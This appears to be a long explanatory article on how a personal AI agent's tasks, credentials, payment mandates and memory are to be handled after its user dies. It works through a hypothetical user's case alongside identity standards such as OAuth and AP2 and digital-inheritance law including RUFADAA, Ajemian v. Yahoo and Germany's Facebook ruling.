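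Ana's daughter needs a much shorter version on 7 May, covering the dog, when bills are due, and whom to phone. The full record might reveal the name of a medicine or that the email to her uncle exists, so it should be held for the executor. The provider should keep the original where neither the agent nor anyone signed in as Ana can edit it.

### How this goes wrong

The following failures are hypothetical, but an agent with ordinary settings could produce any of them.

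Automatic replies should be among the first things the agent turns off after its user dies. Otherwise, a friend who writes to Ana's address to say how much they will miss her may immediately get the reply "Thanks so much for reaching out! I'll get back to you soon." The agent shouldn't replace these replies with expressions of grief, since a mourner may find those just as upsetting coming from software.

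A streaming service renews Ana's annual subscription on 20 May. The agent had stopped making payments, but that didn't stop this one because the company collects it directly. The agent should have listed every renewal it knew about, with its date and the company that collects it, for whoever cancels the payment permissions.

Suppose Ana's dog had been at home, with the agent booking a sitter each morning. After learning of her death, the agent should keep the sitter coming until a person confirms that they have the dog. If neither Ana's daughter nor anyone else replies to the agent, the provider's staff should start making phone calls. If the agent instead cancelled everything and sent a notice to Ana's own inbox, nobody would read it or feed the dog. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes the same fault in office software, where a message bounces back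 to an address that no human checks.

An agent can also be right to pause a task but then wait for instructions from the user who has died. For example, it pauses Ana's kennel booking after her death, asks her to approve an extension, and sends her a reminder every hour until the booking runs out. Many agents refer anything doubtful to the user, so developers need to have those questions go to someone else as soon as somebody reports the user's death.

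## Closing down credentials and payments

Pausing an agent's tasks leaves its credentials working. If the pause fails, or somebody restarts the agent from Ana's laptop, it can still open her mailbox and spend her money. Revoking everything on 7 May would prevent that, but it could leave her executor unable to find or get into her accounts. The provider should therefore revoke the agent's access in stages, starting with its access to her money.

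### What keeps working after a death

The user's death does not by itself disable any of the usual credentials. A service that has not been notified of the death handles the agent's requests as it did before.

| Credential | How long it can last | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored password | Until somebody changes it or the account closes | Change it at the service |
| Passkey | No fixed end | Remove it in the account's settings |
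| Signed-in browser session | Minutes to months, depending on the service | Sign out all devices |
| OAuth access token | Often about an hour | Wait, or revoke it at the service |
| OAuth refresh token | Often until somebody revokes it | Revoke it at the service |
| Card saved with a shop | Until the card expires or the bank blocks it | Tell the bank |
| Signed payment permission for an agent | Until its end date, if it has one | Stop the agent from using it, or tell the wallet or bank |

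Deleting the agent's copy of a password is not enough, because the password still works for anyone else who has it. Deleting the copy may also destroy the only one the estate could have found.

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your mail. The user signs in at the service and approves a list of permissions. The service then gives the agent a short-lived access token and usually a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The user doesn't need to be present for the exchange, so the agent can keep renewing its access for years. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use, but an agent that checks the mail every morning never reaches that limit.

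A passkey has two halves, one kept by the service and the other by the user's phone or password manager. An agent on a cloud computer may have only a browser session that the user opened with the passkey, and never the passkey itself. After the phone locks, that session may be the last working way into the account. Flanagan and colleagues warn that executors may be unable to find or use credentials that depend on a particular device or a fingerprint.

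Reporting a card lost does not always stop charges from shops that have saved it, because card networks can pass them the replacement card's details. The bank needs to know that the customer has died.

### Posing as the user or acting for the user

How cleanly someone can revoke an agent's access to an account depends on how the agent got access. The OpenID Foundation's work distinguishes impersonation, where the agent uses the user's own credentials and appears to be the user, from acting on the user's behalf, where the service can identify both the user and the agent.

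Impersonation is common because services don't have to change anything to allow it. Flanagan and colleagues cite a case from June 2025 in which the social media account of Gerry Connolly, a US congressman who had died, promoted a candidate for his seat without showing readers who was posting.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), another OpenID Foundation paper, describes the alternative, in which the service issues a token that names the user and the agent in separate fields, and records both whenever the agent acts. At present, an agent's request often appears in logs as if the user had made it. If Ana's agent and her daughter had both used her shop password in May, the executor might be unable to tell from the shop's records which of them had placed an order.

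Separate identities would also let a service block the agent without closing the account. An existing OAuth extension for exchanging tokens can record that one party is acting for another, for how long, and in what role, which could be that of an executor. According to Flanagan and colleagues, however, few platforms have implemented this consistently, and most still treat delegation as an unusual case.

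One of the Foundation's working groups is writing a Delegated Authority Specification to standardise how services verify, assign, manage and revoke the power of a person or AI agent to act for somebody else. It could let services end the authority Ana gave the agent in one step and begin the executor's in another, though it is not specifically about death. Services would still have to adopt it, and they would need a reliable way to learn that she had died. IETF's *AI-Auth*, a March 2026 internet draft, takes a similar approach. It requires the user to delegate authority to the agent and records the user in the audit trail.

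Agents that operate a web browser are harder to fit into this because they click the same buttons as a person, which bypasses the permissions that a service attaches to its programming interface. South describes a proposal called Web Bot Auth, which would let an agent's platform prove its identity to a website. A shop could then identify which company's agent was visiting, but it still wouldn't know whether the customer was alive.

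FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* is meant to let agents sign in without holding the user's credentials, under permissions the user can inspect and revoke. The alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced the working group for these standards on 28 April 2026, six days before Ana died (FIDO Alliance (2026)), so her agent would have had to work without them.

### How agent payment schemes handle expiry

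Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open scheme that lets an agent prove to a shop and a payment company what its user approved. The agent does this with signed digital records called mandates, one for the goods and another for the payment.

When the user will be absent, the process has four steps:

1. The user approves an open mandate, which sets limits such as the permitted shops, items and amounts.
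2. The agent finds something within those limits and signs a closed mandate for that one purchase, using its own cryptographic key.
3. The wallet or other company that holds the payment details checks both mandates and releases a payment token.
4. The shop checks the mandate for the goods and takes the payment.

Nobody in this process checks whether the user is alive. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* does not mention death and contains no procedure for revoking a mandate. It recommends that agents let users manage active mandates, but this is little help after the user dies.

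Expiry is optional too. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandates last an hour. But a payment mandate can allow repeated purchases, at intervals from daily to yearly, and doesn't have to set an end date or a maximum number of purchases (AP2's *Payment Mandate*). A user who wanted the agent to restock the kitchen every month could approve a mandate that remains valid for years after their death.

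An open mandate works only with the agent's own key, so the provider can still prevent the agent from turning it into a purchase by blocking all signatures with that key after a report of death. The wallet can also withhold the payment token. Neither measure is certain to stop a purchase if the shop already has the token, so the provider should list such purchases separately for the executor.

Mastercard and Google have also introduced Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised and is compatible with AP2. It has firmer time limits. According to the project's description, authorisation for a purchase the user approves on the spot lasts about 15 minutes, while authorisation for the agent to act alone lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.

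If Ana had signed an authorisation for the $310 appliance at noon on 3 May, it would have expired on 4 May under the 24-hour limit, and the purchase the next day would have failed. Under the 30-day limit, it would have lasted until 2 June. The agent would then have lost its spending power almost four weeks before the executor took office, but it could still have spent money during the first month. Very short limits would force living users to keep approving the same groceries. A 30-day limit combined with an immediate block when somebody reports the death seems a reasonable compromise.

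AP2 lets a shop that is unsure about an order ask the user to come back and confirm it. After a death, a relative who knows the user's phone passcode might be able to confirm the order. The provider should block these requests along with the rest of the agent's spending, so that nobody approves a purchase as Ana.

Closing down the agent's payments should not delete the mandates, because they are also evidence. The one Ana signed would show whether an appliance at that price was within the limits she set, which the executor needs to know before arguing with the shop or the provider.

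### Agents left behind by departed employees

Companies already face a version of this problem when an employee connects an agent to several systems and then leaves, and the agent keeps running with access that nobody monitors. South says a company should retire an unwanted agent by deleting its identity from the central directory, which also invalidates its credentials. The directory sends every connected system an instruction to remove the agent from its access lists, and someone transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. If the company misses a step, an attacker could use the agent's old access to get in.

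South separates this from revocation, which only ends the agent's current access. An agent may still be registered with the service and trusted by it after its token is revoked, so somebody could reconnect it. Ana's executor should check that the agent has stopped working and that it no longer appears in each account's list of connected apps.

This is advice from identity specialists, and it includes no measure of how often companies get it wrong. It is still the closest existing practice, but companies have advantages that households lack. A company usually knows when an employee has left, owns the accounts, and has an administrator who can get in without the employee's password. For consumer products, South expects the user to start the process by deleting the agent or withdrawing its permissions. Ana cannot do either, and her daughter has no administrator's account.

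The provider is best placed to fill the gap. It can respond to a credible report of death the way a company responds to a resignation, by starting a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the family knowing which accounts to ask about.

### The closing-down order

The provider should start this procedure when it receives the report and carry it out in software that the agent's language model cannot override.

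1. **Stop spending.** Block the agent's payment key, saved cards and bank transfers. If the dog's kennel insists on payment, a member of the provider's staff can release that one amount.
2. **Stop sending.** Block email, texts, posts and calendar invitations from the user's accounts. The agent can write to the kennel from an address of its own, as an AI.
3. **Reduce what remains to reading.** Keep the connections that may help the estate, but prevent the agent from changing anything through them.
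4. **List every account.** Record what the agent can reach, how it gets in, and which other accounts depend on it.
5. **Revoke the rest when the executor says so.** Start with accounts that nothing else depends on, and leave the email account until last.

Blocking the agent's spending comes first because money can leave within seconds, and each purchase can create further obligations. Blocking its messages comes soon after because nobody can recall them once they are sent. On 7 May the provider could complete both steps within minutes. The list might take an hour, and the last step has to wait until at least 29 June.

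The one exception to the waiting is a credential that somebody is misusing. The provider should revoke it immediately, even if that makes the executor's work harder.

#### Reducing access to reading

A service may let the agent exchange its token for one with fewer permissions. If it doesn't, the provider can put a gateway between the agent and the service. South describes such gateways as software that intercepts each request and allows or refuses it under a central policy. After the user dies, the policy would let the agent fetch a bank statement but not transfer money.

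A password cannot be limited in this way, so the provider should move stored passwords into a locked vault where the agent cannot use them.

While a connection remains open, the agent should use it only to look for deadlines and security warnings, and should make as few requests as it can. Frequent checks of Ana's Gmail might delay Google's inactivity plan, if she had set one up.

#### Why revoking everything can lock the estate out

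Online accounts depend on one another. If the executor cannot sign in to Ana's electricity account, the company will probably send a reset link to her email address. The email provider may want a code from her phone. Her phone number works only while somebody pays for the plan, and the agent may have been paying for it with the card that has just been blocked.

So even the first step can eventually close the mailbox. Seven weeks without payment could be enough for a phone company to cut off the number and later give it to someone else. On 7 May, the agent should tell Ana's daughter when the next phone bill is due, so she can pay it herself or ask the company to keep the number.

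The executor may prefer to send each company the court's appointment instead of using reset links, and some companies will require it. The executor still needs the mailbox to receive bills and learn about accounts that nobody mentioned. Flanagan and colleagues point out that an executor may never discover some services, leaving no one to manage whatever those services hold. The agent's list could prevent much of that.

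Part of Ana's list might look like this.

| Account | Access after 7 May | What depends on it | When to revoke the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | None, because the agent used it only to post | Nothing | Already done |
| Appliance shop | Reading orders | The return of the $310 purchase | After the executor settles the purchase |
| Broker | Reading balances | Tax records and the sale of the shares | After the executor has the statements |
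| Bank | Reading statements | Bills, rent and the phone plan | After the bank opens an estate account |
| Phone plan | Reading bills | Sign-in codes for email and the bank | After the executor no longer needs the codes |
| Email | Reading, for deadlines only | Password resets for everything above | Last |

The list should show how the agent gets into each account but leave out the passwords and tokens themselves. Otherwise, anyone who found it could undo the first three steps.

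#### Checking that revocation worked

South calls revocation "largely unsolved" when agents pass their authority to other agents. Ana's agent might have asked a travel company's agent to watch the flight and given it a copy of its token with narrower permissions. Some kinds of token let the holder make such a copy without contacting the service that issued the original, so cancelling the access of Ana's agent would not necessarily cancel the copy.

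The OpenID Foundation has a system for sending security alerts between services, and a newer command that lets an identity provider tell another service to end a user's access. Both could quickly alert services to a user's death, if the services involved support them. South also suggests limiting the number of times a credential can be used, which reduces the damage if it is revoked late. For example, a token that allows only three flight searches is fairly harmless after its owner dies.

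Until such methods are common, the provider should revoke each permission at the service that issued it, check that a harmless request using that permission fails, and record the result.

### Why the agent should not give relatives passwords

Ana's daughter may ask for the email password on the first evening after Ana's death for a good reason, such as finding the kennel's phone number. The agent should give her the number but withhold the password.

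Flanagan and colleagues note that some terms of service forbid anyone to pose as a dead account holder or even to possess their credentials, yet people planning their estates are often advised to write down their passwords for the family. A service that discovers someone else has logged in could close the account before the executor has seen it.

Criminal law may also apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains a similar offence. It is unclear whether a relative is authorised to use a password that the user shared while alive. The user's permission may have ended at death, and the service may never have given permission.

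United States v. Nosal (2016) shows that a password holder's consent does not always make it legal for someone else to use the password. Former employees of a recruitment firm took data for a competing business by using the login of a current employee, who had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of their associate, David Nosal, because the firm had withdrawn their access. A daughter looking for funeral contacts is in a very different position, and a prosecutor would probably not charge her. But a provider that routinely gave out passwords would be taking the risk of prosecution on behalf of thousands of families.

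Most families are more likely to face a quarrel than a prosecution. If money is later found missing, a daughter who signed in as Ana cannot easily prove that she only looked up an address, because the bank's records list the login as Ana's. By refusing her access on 7 May, the agent protects her from that accusation.

If Ana had wanted her daughter to have the passwords, she could have set up emergency access in a password manager. The agent should not obstruct such an arrangement, but it should not create one after she has died.

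### Agents on a home computer

Some people run an agent on their own laptop or on a small computer at home. No company can pause it, so either someone in the house or the outside services must carry out the first three steps.

If the agent uses an AI model hosted by a company, it will stop working when the company cancels the account or the payments fail. An agent whose model is stored on the machine it runs on needs only electricity to keep running, and an internet connection to reach the user's accounts. It may restart by itself after a power cut.

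Whoever finds the computer should disconnect it from the internet and leave it switched on. This stops the agent from spending or sending anything new while keeping its memory intact. If the disk is encrypted and nobody knows the password, turning the computer off may make the memory and the list of accounts unreadable. Nobody should reset or sell the computer until the executor has decided what to keep.

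Disconnecting the agent will not stop a copy running on a rented server, or a payment that a shop collects directly. A relative should therefore report the death to the bank the same day. The executor can later remove the agent's access at each service, again leaving the email account until last.

People who run their own agents can make closing down credentials and payments much easier. They can give the agent a separate card with a low limit, set its permissions to expire every month, and use a simple, separate program to cut its internet connection unless they renew it each week. This would sometimes disconnect the agent while its owner is on holiday, but someone who lives alone may have nobody else to disconnect it after they die. Owners should also label the computer with what it runs, how to disconnect it and whom to call.

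## Finding who may take over

Access is the right to receive records from a dead person's account, and control is the right to give the agent instructions. An executor with a copy of Ana's 300 notes has access, but would need control to have the agent write to her landlord or finish the report for her client. US law on dead people's accounts deals almost entirely with access, so an executor can hold every record the agent made without any clear right to use the agent.

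The difference matters less for a bank account, because an executor who has read the statements can ask the bank to pay a bill, and the bank has staff and rules for handling such requests. AI companies appear to have no similar process for agents.

### How RUFADAA works

The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA) is a model law for US states to adopt. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor or trustee. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws, produced a first version in 2014 that gave fiduciaries the same access to digital assets as to physical ones. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Uniform Law Commission Revises the Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) reports that industry groups thought this went too far, and that only Delaware had enacted a version of it by the middle of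 2015.

The commission approved a narrower version in July 2015, and most states had adopted it by late 2017. The sponsor's summary of the Massachusetts bill *An Act clarifying the rights of fiduciaries to access digital assets*, on a page from April 2026, lists only Delaware, Louisiana, Massachusetts and Puerto Rico as lacking a uniform law of this kind.

California passed its version as *Assembly Bill No. 691* (2016). It covers Ana's accounts because she lived in California when she died, even if the company holding them is in another state.

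The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) ranks the places where a user's wishes might appear:

1. **The platform's own tool.** If the user chose a recipient there, or chose to share nothing, that choice overrides a will that conflicts with it. The tool must be separate from the terms of service and let the user change the choice at any time.
2. **A will or similar record.** If the user did not use a tool, or the company has none, the user can allow or forbid disclosure in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record.
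3. **The terms of service.** These apply if the user left no direction.
4. **The act's default rules.** These apply if the terms of service do not cover the subject.

AI companies appear to offer no such tool for an agent's memory, so Ana's case starts with her will or a similar record. The act's definition of a record includes stored text that somebody can retrieve. Her one-page instruction sheet should qualify, and a chat in which she told the agent that her daughter could read everything might too. A note in which the agent only inferred that she wanted this is much weaker, because it doesn't record anything she said.

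The executor has to send the company a copy of whichever record shows Ana's consent, which is hard to do if the only copy is in the account the executor is trying to open.

#### Stricter rules for messages

The default rules separate the content of messages from everything else. In California, Public.Law's *Probate Code section 876* has the rule for content.

| | Content of messages | Other digital assets, and a list of who wrote to whom and when |
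|---|---|---|
| When the company must disclose | The user consented or a court orders it | Always, unless the user forbade it or a court directs otherwise |
| What the executor must send | A written request, death certificate, proof of appointment, and a record of the user's consent if the user did not use a tool | A written request, death certificate and proof of appointment |
| What the company may also request | Proof that the account was the user's, or court findings on consent, federal privacy law or the estate's needs | Proof that the account was the user's, or a sworn statement or court finding that the estate needs the material |

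Under both the uniform act and California's 2016 text, the company has 60 days to comply once it has the required documents. If Ana's executor sent everything on 29 June, the company would have until 28 August, 116 days after her death. It may charge a reasonable fee and may insist on a court order before complying.

#### What the executor receives

The company chooses how to comply. It can open the whole account to the executor, open as much as the executor's work requires, or hand over a copy. A copy gives the executor no control over the agent. According to the Uniform Law Commission's comments, the company does not have to let an executor take over the user's contract if it can comply in another way.

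The comments also explain that access to a record does not include the right to make transactions with the underlying asset. Under RUFADAA, an executor may read the records of Ana's 200 shares, but the power to sell them comes from probate law.

Even an executor with full access to the account must follow its terms of service and may not impersonate the user. So Ana's executor could not use that access to have the agent send an email as Ana.

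Parts of the act fit a mailbox better than an agent's memory. The company only has to copy what Ana could have opened herself if she were alive. That covers her chats and the summary page, but perhaps not the search index or notes the product never displayed. The company does not have to disclose anything a user deleted, since deletion suggests that they did not want a fiduciary to see it. But an agent also deletes things when it rewrites its own notes, and those deletions are not evidence of what Ana wanted.

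Ana's sheet lets the executor read 180 notes and keeps the other 120 closed. A company may decline a partial request if separating the material would be an undue burden. The commission gives the example of a request for "any email pertaining to financial matters", which would require the company to sort through the whole mailbox. A court can then order disclosure of everything, nothing or a range of dates, or have a judge review the material privately. An AI company has a weaker claim of undue burden because it can sort 300 notes in seconds. A person should still check the result, because one mistake could reveal something shared in confidence.

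### What Ajemian v. Yahoo decided

RUFADAA is stricter about content because of the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986. The Act prohibits companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of stored messages, but it allows some exceptions, including disclosure with the "lawful consent" of the sender or recipient. The leading case on whether an executor can give that consent for a dead person is *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2017), from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court.

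John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in August 2006, without a will or any instructions about his Yahoo email account. His brother Robert said he had set up the account but forgotten the password. A court appointed Robert and their sister Marianne to administer the estate. After they obtained a court order, Yahoo gave them the senders, recipients and times of the messages, but refused to release the messages themselves. The siblings sued Yahoo in 2009.

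They first argued that they were John's agents, since the federal law allows disclosure to a recipient's agent. The court rejected this because an agent is under the control of the person they represent, whereas a probate court appoints administrators and can remove them.

The siblings' second argument, that they could consent for John, succeeded. Yahoo argued that only a living user could consent. The court pointed out that Congress had written "lawful consent", not "actual consent", and that administrators already consent for the dead in many other matters, such as waiving the confidentiality of their conversations with a lawyer. It would not assume, without a clear sign, that Congress meant to override state probate law.

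Federal law therefore allowed Yahoo to release the emails, but the court did not order it to. Yahoo also relied on its terms of service, which gave it "sole discretion" to close accounts and discard their contents, and the court sent that dispute back to the lower court. It left open whether John had agreed to those terms and whether they would be enforceable. It also did not rule on whether emails are property of the estate, because Yahoo had not challenged the lower court's view that they were.

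Chief Justice Gants, writing 11 years after John's death, would have ended the case by ordering disclosure. He argued that a right to discard messages did not include a right to destroy them after the estate had gone to court for them, and that further litigation would cost Yahoo very little but burden the estate heavily.

Yahoo's successor, Oath Holdings (2018), asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether an administrator can consent for a user who left no sign of actual consent. The Court declined to hear the case. The Massachusetts ruling doesn't bind a California court, though Ana's executor could cite it. It would be most useful if she had left no consent, because a California court that orders disclosure must find that the disclosure doesn't violate the federal law.

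### Whether chats with an AI count as messages

Ana's executor needs her consent or a court order to read her chats with her agent if they count as "electronic communications". Otherwise, the company must disclose them by default, as it would her photos. RUFADAA was completed in 2015 and does not discuss chatbots, so the chats could fall into either category.

The wording of the federal law favours treating chats as communications. It covers almost any transfer of "writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire or similar means, and a message typed to a cloud agent is a transfer of writing. The law also protects material held by a "remote computing service", which offers computer storage or processing to the public. AI companies store and process chats, so they fit that description fairly well.

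The case against starts with the fact that Ana was writing to software, not to another person. The Uniform Law Commission describes electronic communications as email, texts and other messages "between private parties". In Ajemian, the court cited an earlier decision that defined "contents" as a person's intended message to another.

Treating her chats as messages to the company may not keep them private, because a message's recipient can consent to its disclosure, so the company could consent for itself. In its comments, the commission makes a similar argument that banks may release messages they exchanged with a dead customer. The comparison is imperfect because the commission says the federal law does not cover banks, whereas an AI company that stores chats and sends email for users may well be covered.

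A court might also find that the Stored Communications Act does not protect Ana's chats if the company's terms let it train models on them. The Act protects material held by a remote computing service only if the company is not allowed to look at the contents for purposes other than storage or processing.

A court would probably treat the transcripts as communications, because the federal statute's definition is broad and a comment on a state model law cannot narrow it. Emails that the agent sent or received for Ana are more clearly communications, since they went between people.

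The agent's notes are harder to classify. Ana never sent them and may never have received them, so they could count as ordinary digital assets. Her executor would then get the 80 notes on her health and private life by default, but would need her consent to read the chats they came from. A court could avoid that odd result by treating the notes as content, which is defined to include information about the substance of a message. A note that summarises a private chat fits that definition reasonably well.

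Until courts settle this, companies should apply the stricter rule to both chats and notes. An executor who needs them should ask for one court order that covers both. Ana could have avoided most of the problem by adding a sentence to her will that consented to the release of chats and notes about her household and money.

### Digital inheritance outside the US

Other countries have different ideas about who succeeds the user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to dead people's data, and its Recital 27 lets each member state make its own rules. The regulation still protects living people who appear in an agent's memory, which would matter for Ana's 40 notes of what others had confided.

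#### Germany

In July 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in favour of parents who wanted to read their dead daughter's Facebook messages. The 15-year-old had died in 2012 after an underground train hit her in Berlin, and her parents wanted to learn whether she had killed herself. They had her password, but Facebook had turned the account into a memorial, which blocked the login.

The court held that the girl's contract with Facebook had passed to her parents as her heirs. In Germany, heirs also receive private letters and diaries, and the court saw no reason to treat digital messages differently. Neither the secrecy of telecommunications nor data protection law prevented access. The court reasoned that people who write to an account cannot be sure that only its owner will read the message.

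Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In August 2020 the same court ruled that this was not enough, and that the parents had to be able to move around the account as their daughter could have, but without actively using it. So the court distinguished reading an account from acting through it, even though heirs could inherit the contract.

If Ana had lived in Berlin and her daughter had been her only heir, her daughter would have taken over the contract with the agent's provider on 4 May, without the 53-day wait for an executor. The provider could still have asked for proof of the inheritance. It is less certain that she could also have given the agent instructions, but she would have had a good argument for using it to manage property she had inherited, since that would not require the agent to pose as her mother.

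#### France, China and India

France lets people leave directives on whether to keep, erase or share their personal data after death, and name someone to carry them out. Directives for a particular service need the user's specific consent, so a company cannot obtain them through its general terms. Without directives, heirs can get the information they need to settle the estate, receive digital items that resemble family mementos, and have the company close the account. This would suit Ana's case fairly well, because heirs could get the household notes and family photos without getting access to everything else.

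Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. China's Civil Code includes siblings among close relatives. Ana's daughter and her estranged brother could therefore both make requests, and Article 49 does not rank them.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets a person nominate someone to exercise their data rights after death or incapacity. In November 2025, the government set a timetable that delayed this provision until May 2027. A nominee could ask a company for the person's data or have it erased, but nomination alone would not give them the estate's money or the power to run an agent.

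#### The UK and the European Law Institute

The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 became law on 2 December 2025. It confirms that, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right that a court can enforce, the law's two traditional categories. This helps the heirs of people who owned cryptocurrency. The act does not settle whether an agent's notes are property, and English courts have been reluctant to treat information alone as property. It also does not require a company to give an executor anything.

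The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, has a project on succession to digital assets, data and other digital remains. Common rules would help families whose accounts and heirs are in different countries, but the institute's proposals have no legal force until a legislature adopts them.

### Who may instruct the agent

The table shows how US law applies to the people most likely to claim control. Because the law rarely addresses instructions to an AI agent, the last column is partly a recommendation.

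| Person | What they may receive | What they may have the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | What the user allowed, and most other digital assets by default | Work for the estate, if the provider permits it, but never as the user |
| Heir | Nothing under RUFADAA merely for being an heir | Nothing until they have a right to the property concerned |
| Legacy contact | The data the user chose to share on that platform | Nothing that spends the estate's money or makes commitments |
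| Spouse who shared the agent | Their own chats and records the couple shared | Their own tasks |
| Company that runs the agent | What it already stores | Pause, preserve its memory, and take narrow emergency steps |

#### The executor

The executor has the strongest claim. Executors manage the estate's property and can pay people to help, so they can presumably use software. RUFADAA holds them to duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. If an executor has the agent sell a car and the sale goes badly, the heirs know whom to hold responsible.

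As the Ajemian court explained, a court-appointed administrator answers to the court and is not the dead person's legal agent. The executor's authority therefore does not come from Ana's instructions to her AI agent, and the provider should give the executor a separate role with its own login and new spending limits. Restarting Ana's old account may also restore permissions nobody remembers she gave. If she had let the AI agent spend up to $500 without asking, for example, that permission should not carry over.

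Many executors will be better off with a copy of the records. They can read about the $310 appliance and return it themselves, without supervising an agent that learned its habits from someone else.

#### The heir and the legacy contact

Ana's daughter probably has a right to inherit. In California, property passes to the heirs at death but remains subject to administration, so an executor may first have to use it to pay debts. RUFADAA does not cover relatives who are not fiduciaries. If the daughter tells the agent to sell the shares and send her the money, the agent should refuse, even if she will soon receive all of it.

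Ana's choice of a legacy contact is a poor basis for letting that person direct an agent that can spend money, even if the alternative is a court appointee she never met. According to the Uniform Law Commission, a contact can do much of a fiduciary's work without having to meet the same legal standard. That is acceptable for someone who receives photos, but a contact who controlled spending would have no clear legal duty to put the estate's interests first.

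#### A spouse who shared the agent

Suppose Ana had been married and her husband had used the same agent. Stopping the agent altogether would also interrupt his prescriptions and appointments. He can keep giving it instructions about his own affairs, and he can take over shared ones such as the rent if he pays with money he is entitled to use. He should not gain control of Ana's separate investments or access to her 80 private notes just because they once shared a login.

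If the user shared the agent with someone who is still alive, the provider should ask that person which tasks are theirs and move those tasks to a separate account. If the agent kept a single memory for both people, someone will have to sort it, and notes that could belong to either should stay closed to the survivor until the executor agrees to release them.

A shared account may also obstruct the executor. Under California's 2016 text, a company may refuse an executor's request if it knows of any lawful access to the account after the user died. The uniform act counts only access after the company received the request. If Ana's husband kept using the agent and her friend was the executor, the provider might refuse the friend and leave the two to argue over the records. A provider can avoid this by giving each of them what they are entitled to.

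#### The company that runs the agent

The provider can stop the agent in seconds, which gives it the most practical control, but it has the least right to act for the estate. RUFADAA leaves intact the provider's rights under its terms of service, which may let it close an account but do not authorize it to manage Ana's money.

The act protects companies that disclose data in good faith and follow its rules, but it does not clearly protect a provider that knows the user has died and lets the agent keep trading or answering messages.

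### Ana's 53 days without an executor

The daughter reports Ana's death on 7 May, and for the next 53 days possibly nobody can lawfully take full control of the agent. That wait is not unusually long. Orange County Family Law, a law firm's site, estimates that courts generally issue "letters", the document that proves an executor's authority, four to six weeks after the request for probate. On that estimate, somebody requested probate for Ana's estate between about 18 May and 1 June.

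If Ana left a will, the executor it names can secure her flat before receiving letters of appointment, but cannot demand her data under RUFADAA without those letters or another accepted document.

A provider should wait for the letters even if someone sends it a court order. According to Public.Law, a California order appointing an executor must carry a warning in capital letters that the appointment is not yet effective. Software that searches a document for the words "appointed" and "executor" could easily miss the warning.

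#### Emergency appointments

A court can appoint someone sooner if the judge agrees that the estate cannot wait. Public.Law's *Probate Code section 8540* calls this person a special administrator, whom the court can appoint for a fixed period or for particular acts. The court can do this at any time and without notice to anyone, according to Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011). The court ordinarily prefers the person who would be entitled to the permanent role, but it can choose the public administrator, a county official.

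Ana's ten tasks probably would not justify an emergency appointment if the agent has paused properly and somebody is looking after the dog. An appointment would make more sense if she had run an online shop with orders to fill, or if her provider were about to delete the account. Her daughter could then ask for an order limited to preserving the agent's memory and the list of accounts.

According to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*, a special administrator appointed for one act has no duty to do anything else to protect the estate. The provider should therefore record exactly which instructions the appointment order covers and keep the other tasks paused.

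RUFADAA counts special administrators as personal representatives, its term for executors and people in similar roles, so they can request the dead user's data. But the provider has 60 days to respond. If a court appointed Ana's daughter on 12 May and she sent a complete request that day, the deadline would be 11 July, after the permanent executor had taken office. In an emergency, she would need the provider to cooperate or the court to order faster action.

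#### Small estates

Some families don't need an executor. In California, heirs can collect a small estate's personal property with an affidavit, a sworn statement that they are entitled to it. They must wait at least 40 days after the death, according to California Courts' *Small estate affidavit to transfer personal property*. For deaths since April 2025, the estate can be worth up to $208,850, excluding many kinds of property, according to the Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Affidavit for Collection of Personal Property*.

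For Ana, the 40 days end on 13 June, 16 days before the executor takes office. But the affidavit can't be used while a probate case is pending unless the executor gives written permission, and somebody has probably opened Ana's case by then. Her daughter could use it only if the estate were small enough and nobody had asked the court for an executor.

California accepts the affidavit in place of letters when someone requests a dead user's data. The daughter could use it to obtain the household notes and then collect the bank balance, but it would not give her Ana's authority over the agent. If she wanted an agent to manage that property, she could give the records to her own agent.

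So the provider takes care of a paused agent for most of the 53 days. The provider should tell the daughter which documents it will accept and where to send them. Otherwise, the executor may take all of July to find out that the provider requires a certified copy.

### When the legacy contact and the executor disagree

Suppose Ana used her agent's legacy tool to name a friend to receive some of her data. Her later will gives her executor all her digital records and tells the provider to share nothing with the friend. The friend still gets the data Ana chose to share, provided she could have changed that choice at any time. This is true even though the will is more recent, which may surprise an executor who knows that a new will normally replaces an old one.

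The executor may still get access even though Ana named her friend. Unless Ana used the tool to forbid other disclosure, the executor can ask for her ordinary digital assets and rely on the will as consent to read her messages. The provider can give the friend and the executor a copy each. If Ana had chosen in the tool to share nothing, the executor might need a court order even to see her bills.

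The friend's right to data also does not include whatever the data gives access to. If an email contains a $200 refund voucher, the friend may be able to read the email, but the money belongs to the estate.

Authority over deletion is harder to divide between the friend and the executor. The friend might want to erase Ana's chats to protect her privacy, while the executor needs them for a dispute with the car seller. RUFADAA is unclear about whether a legacy contact may ask the company to close an account. One section lets a fiduciary do so and doesn't mention legacy contacts, but another sets a deadline for closure requests from either. The provider should refuse to delete anything while the executor objects, because a court can still order deletion later but can't restore erased chats.

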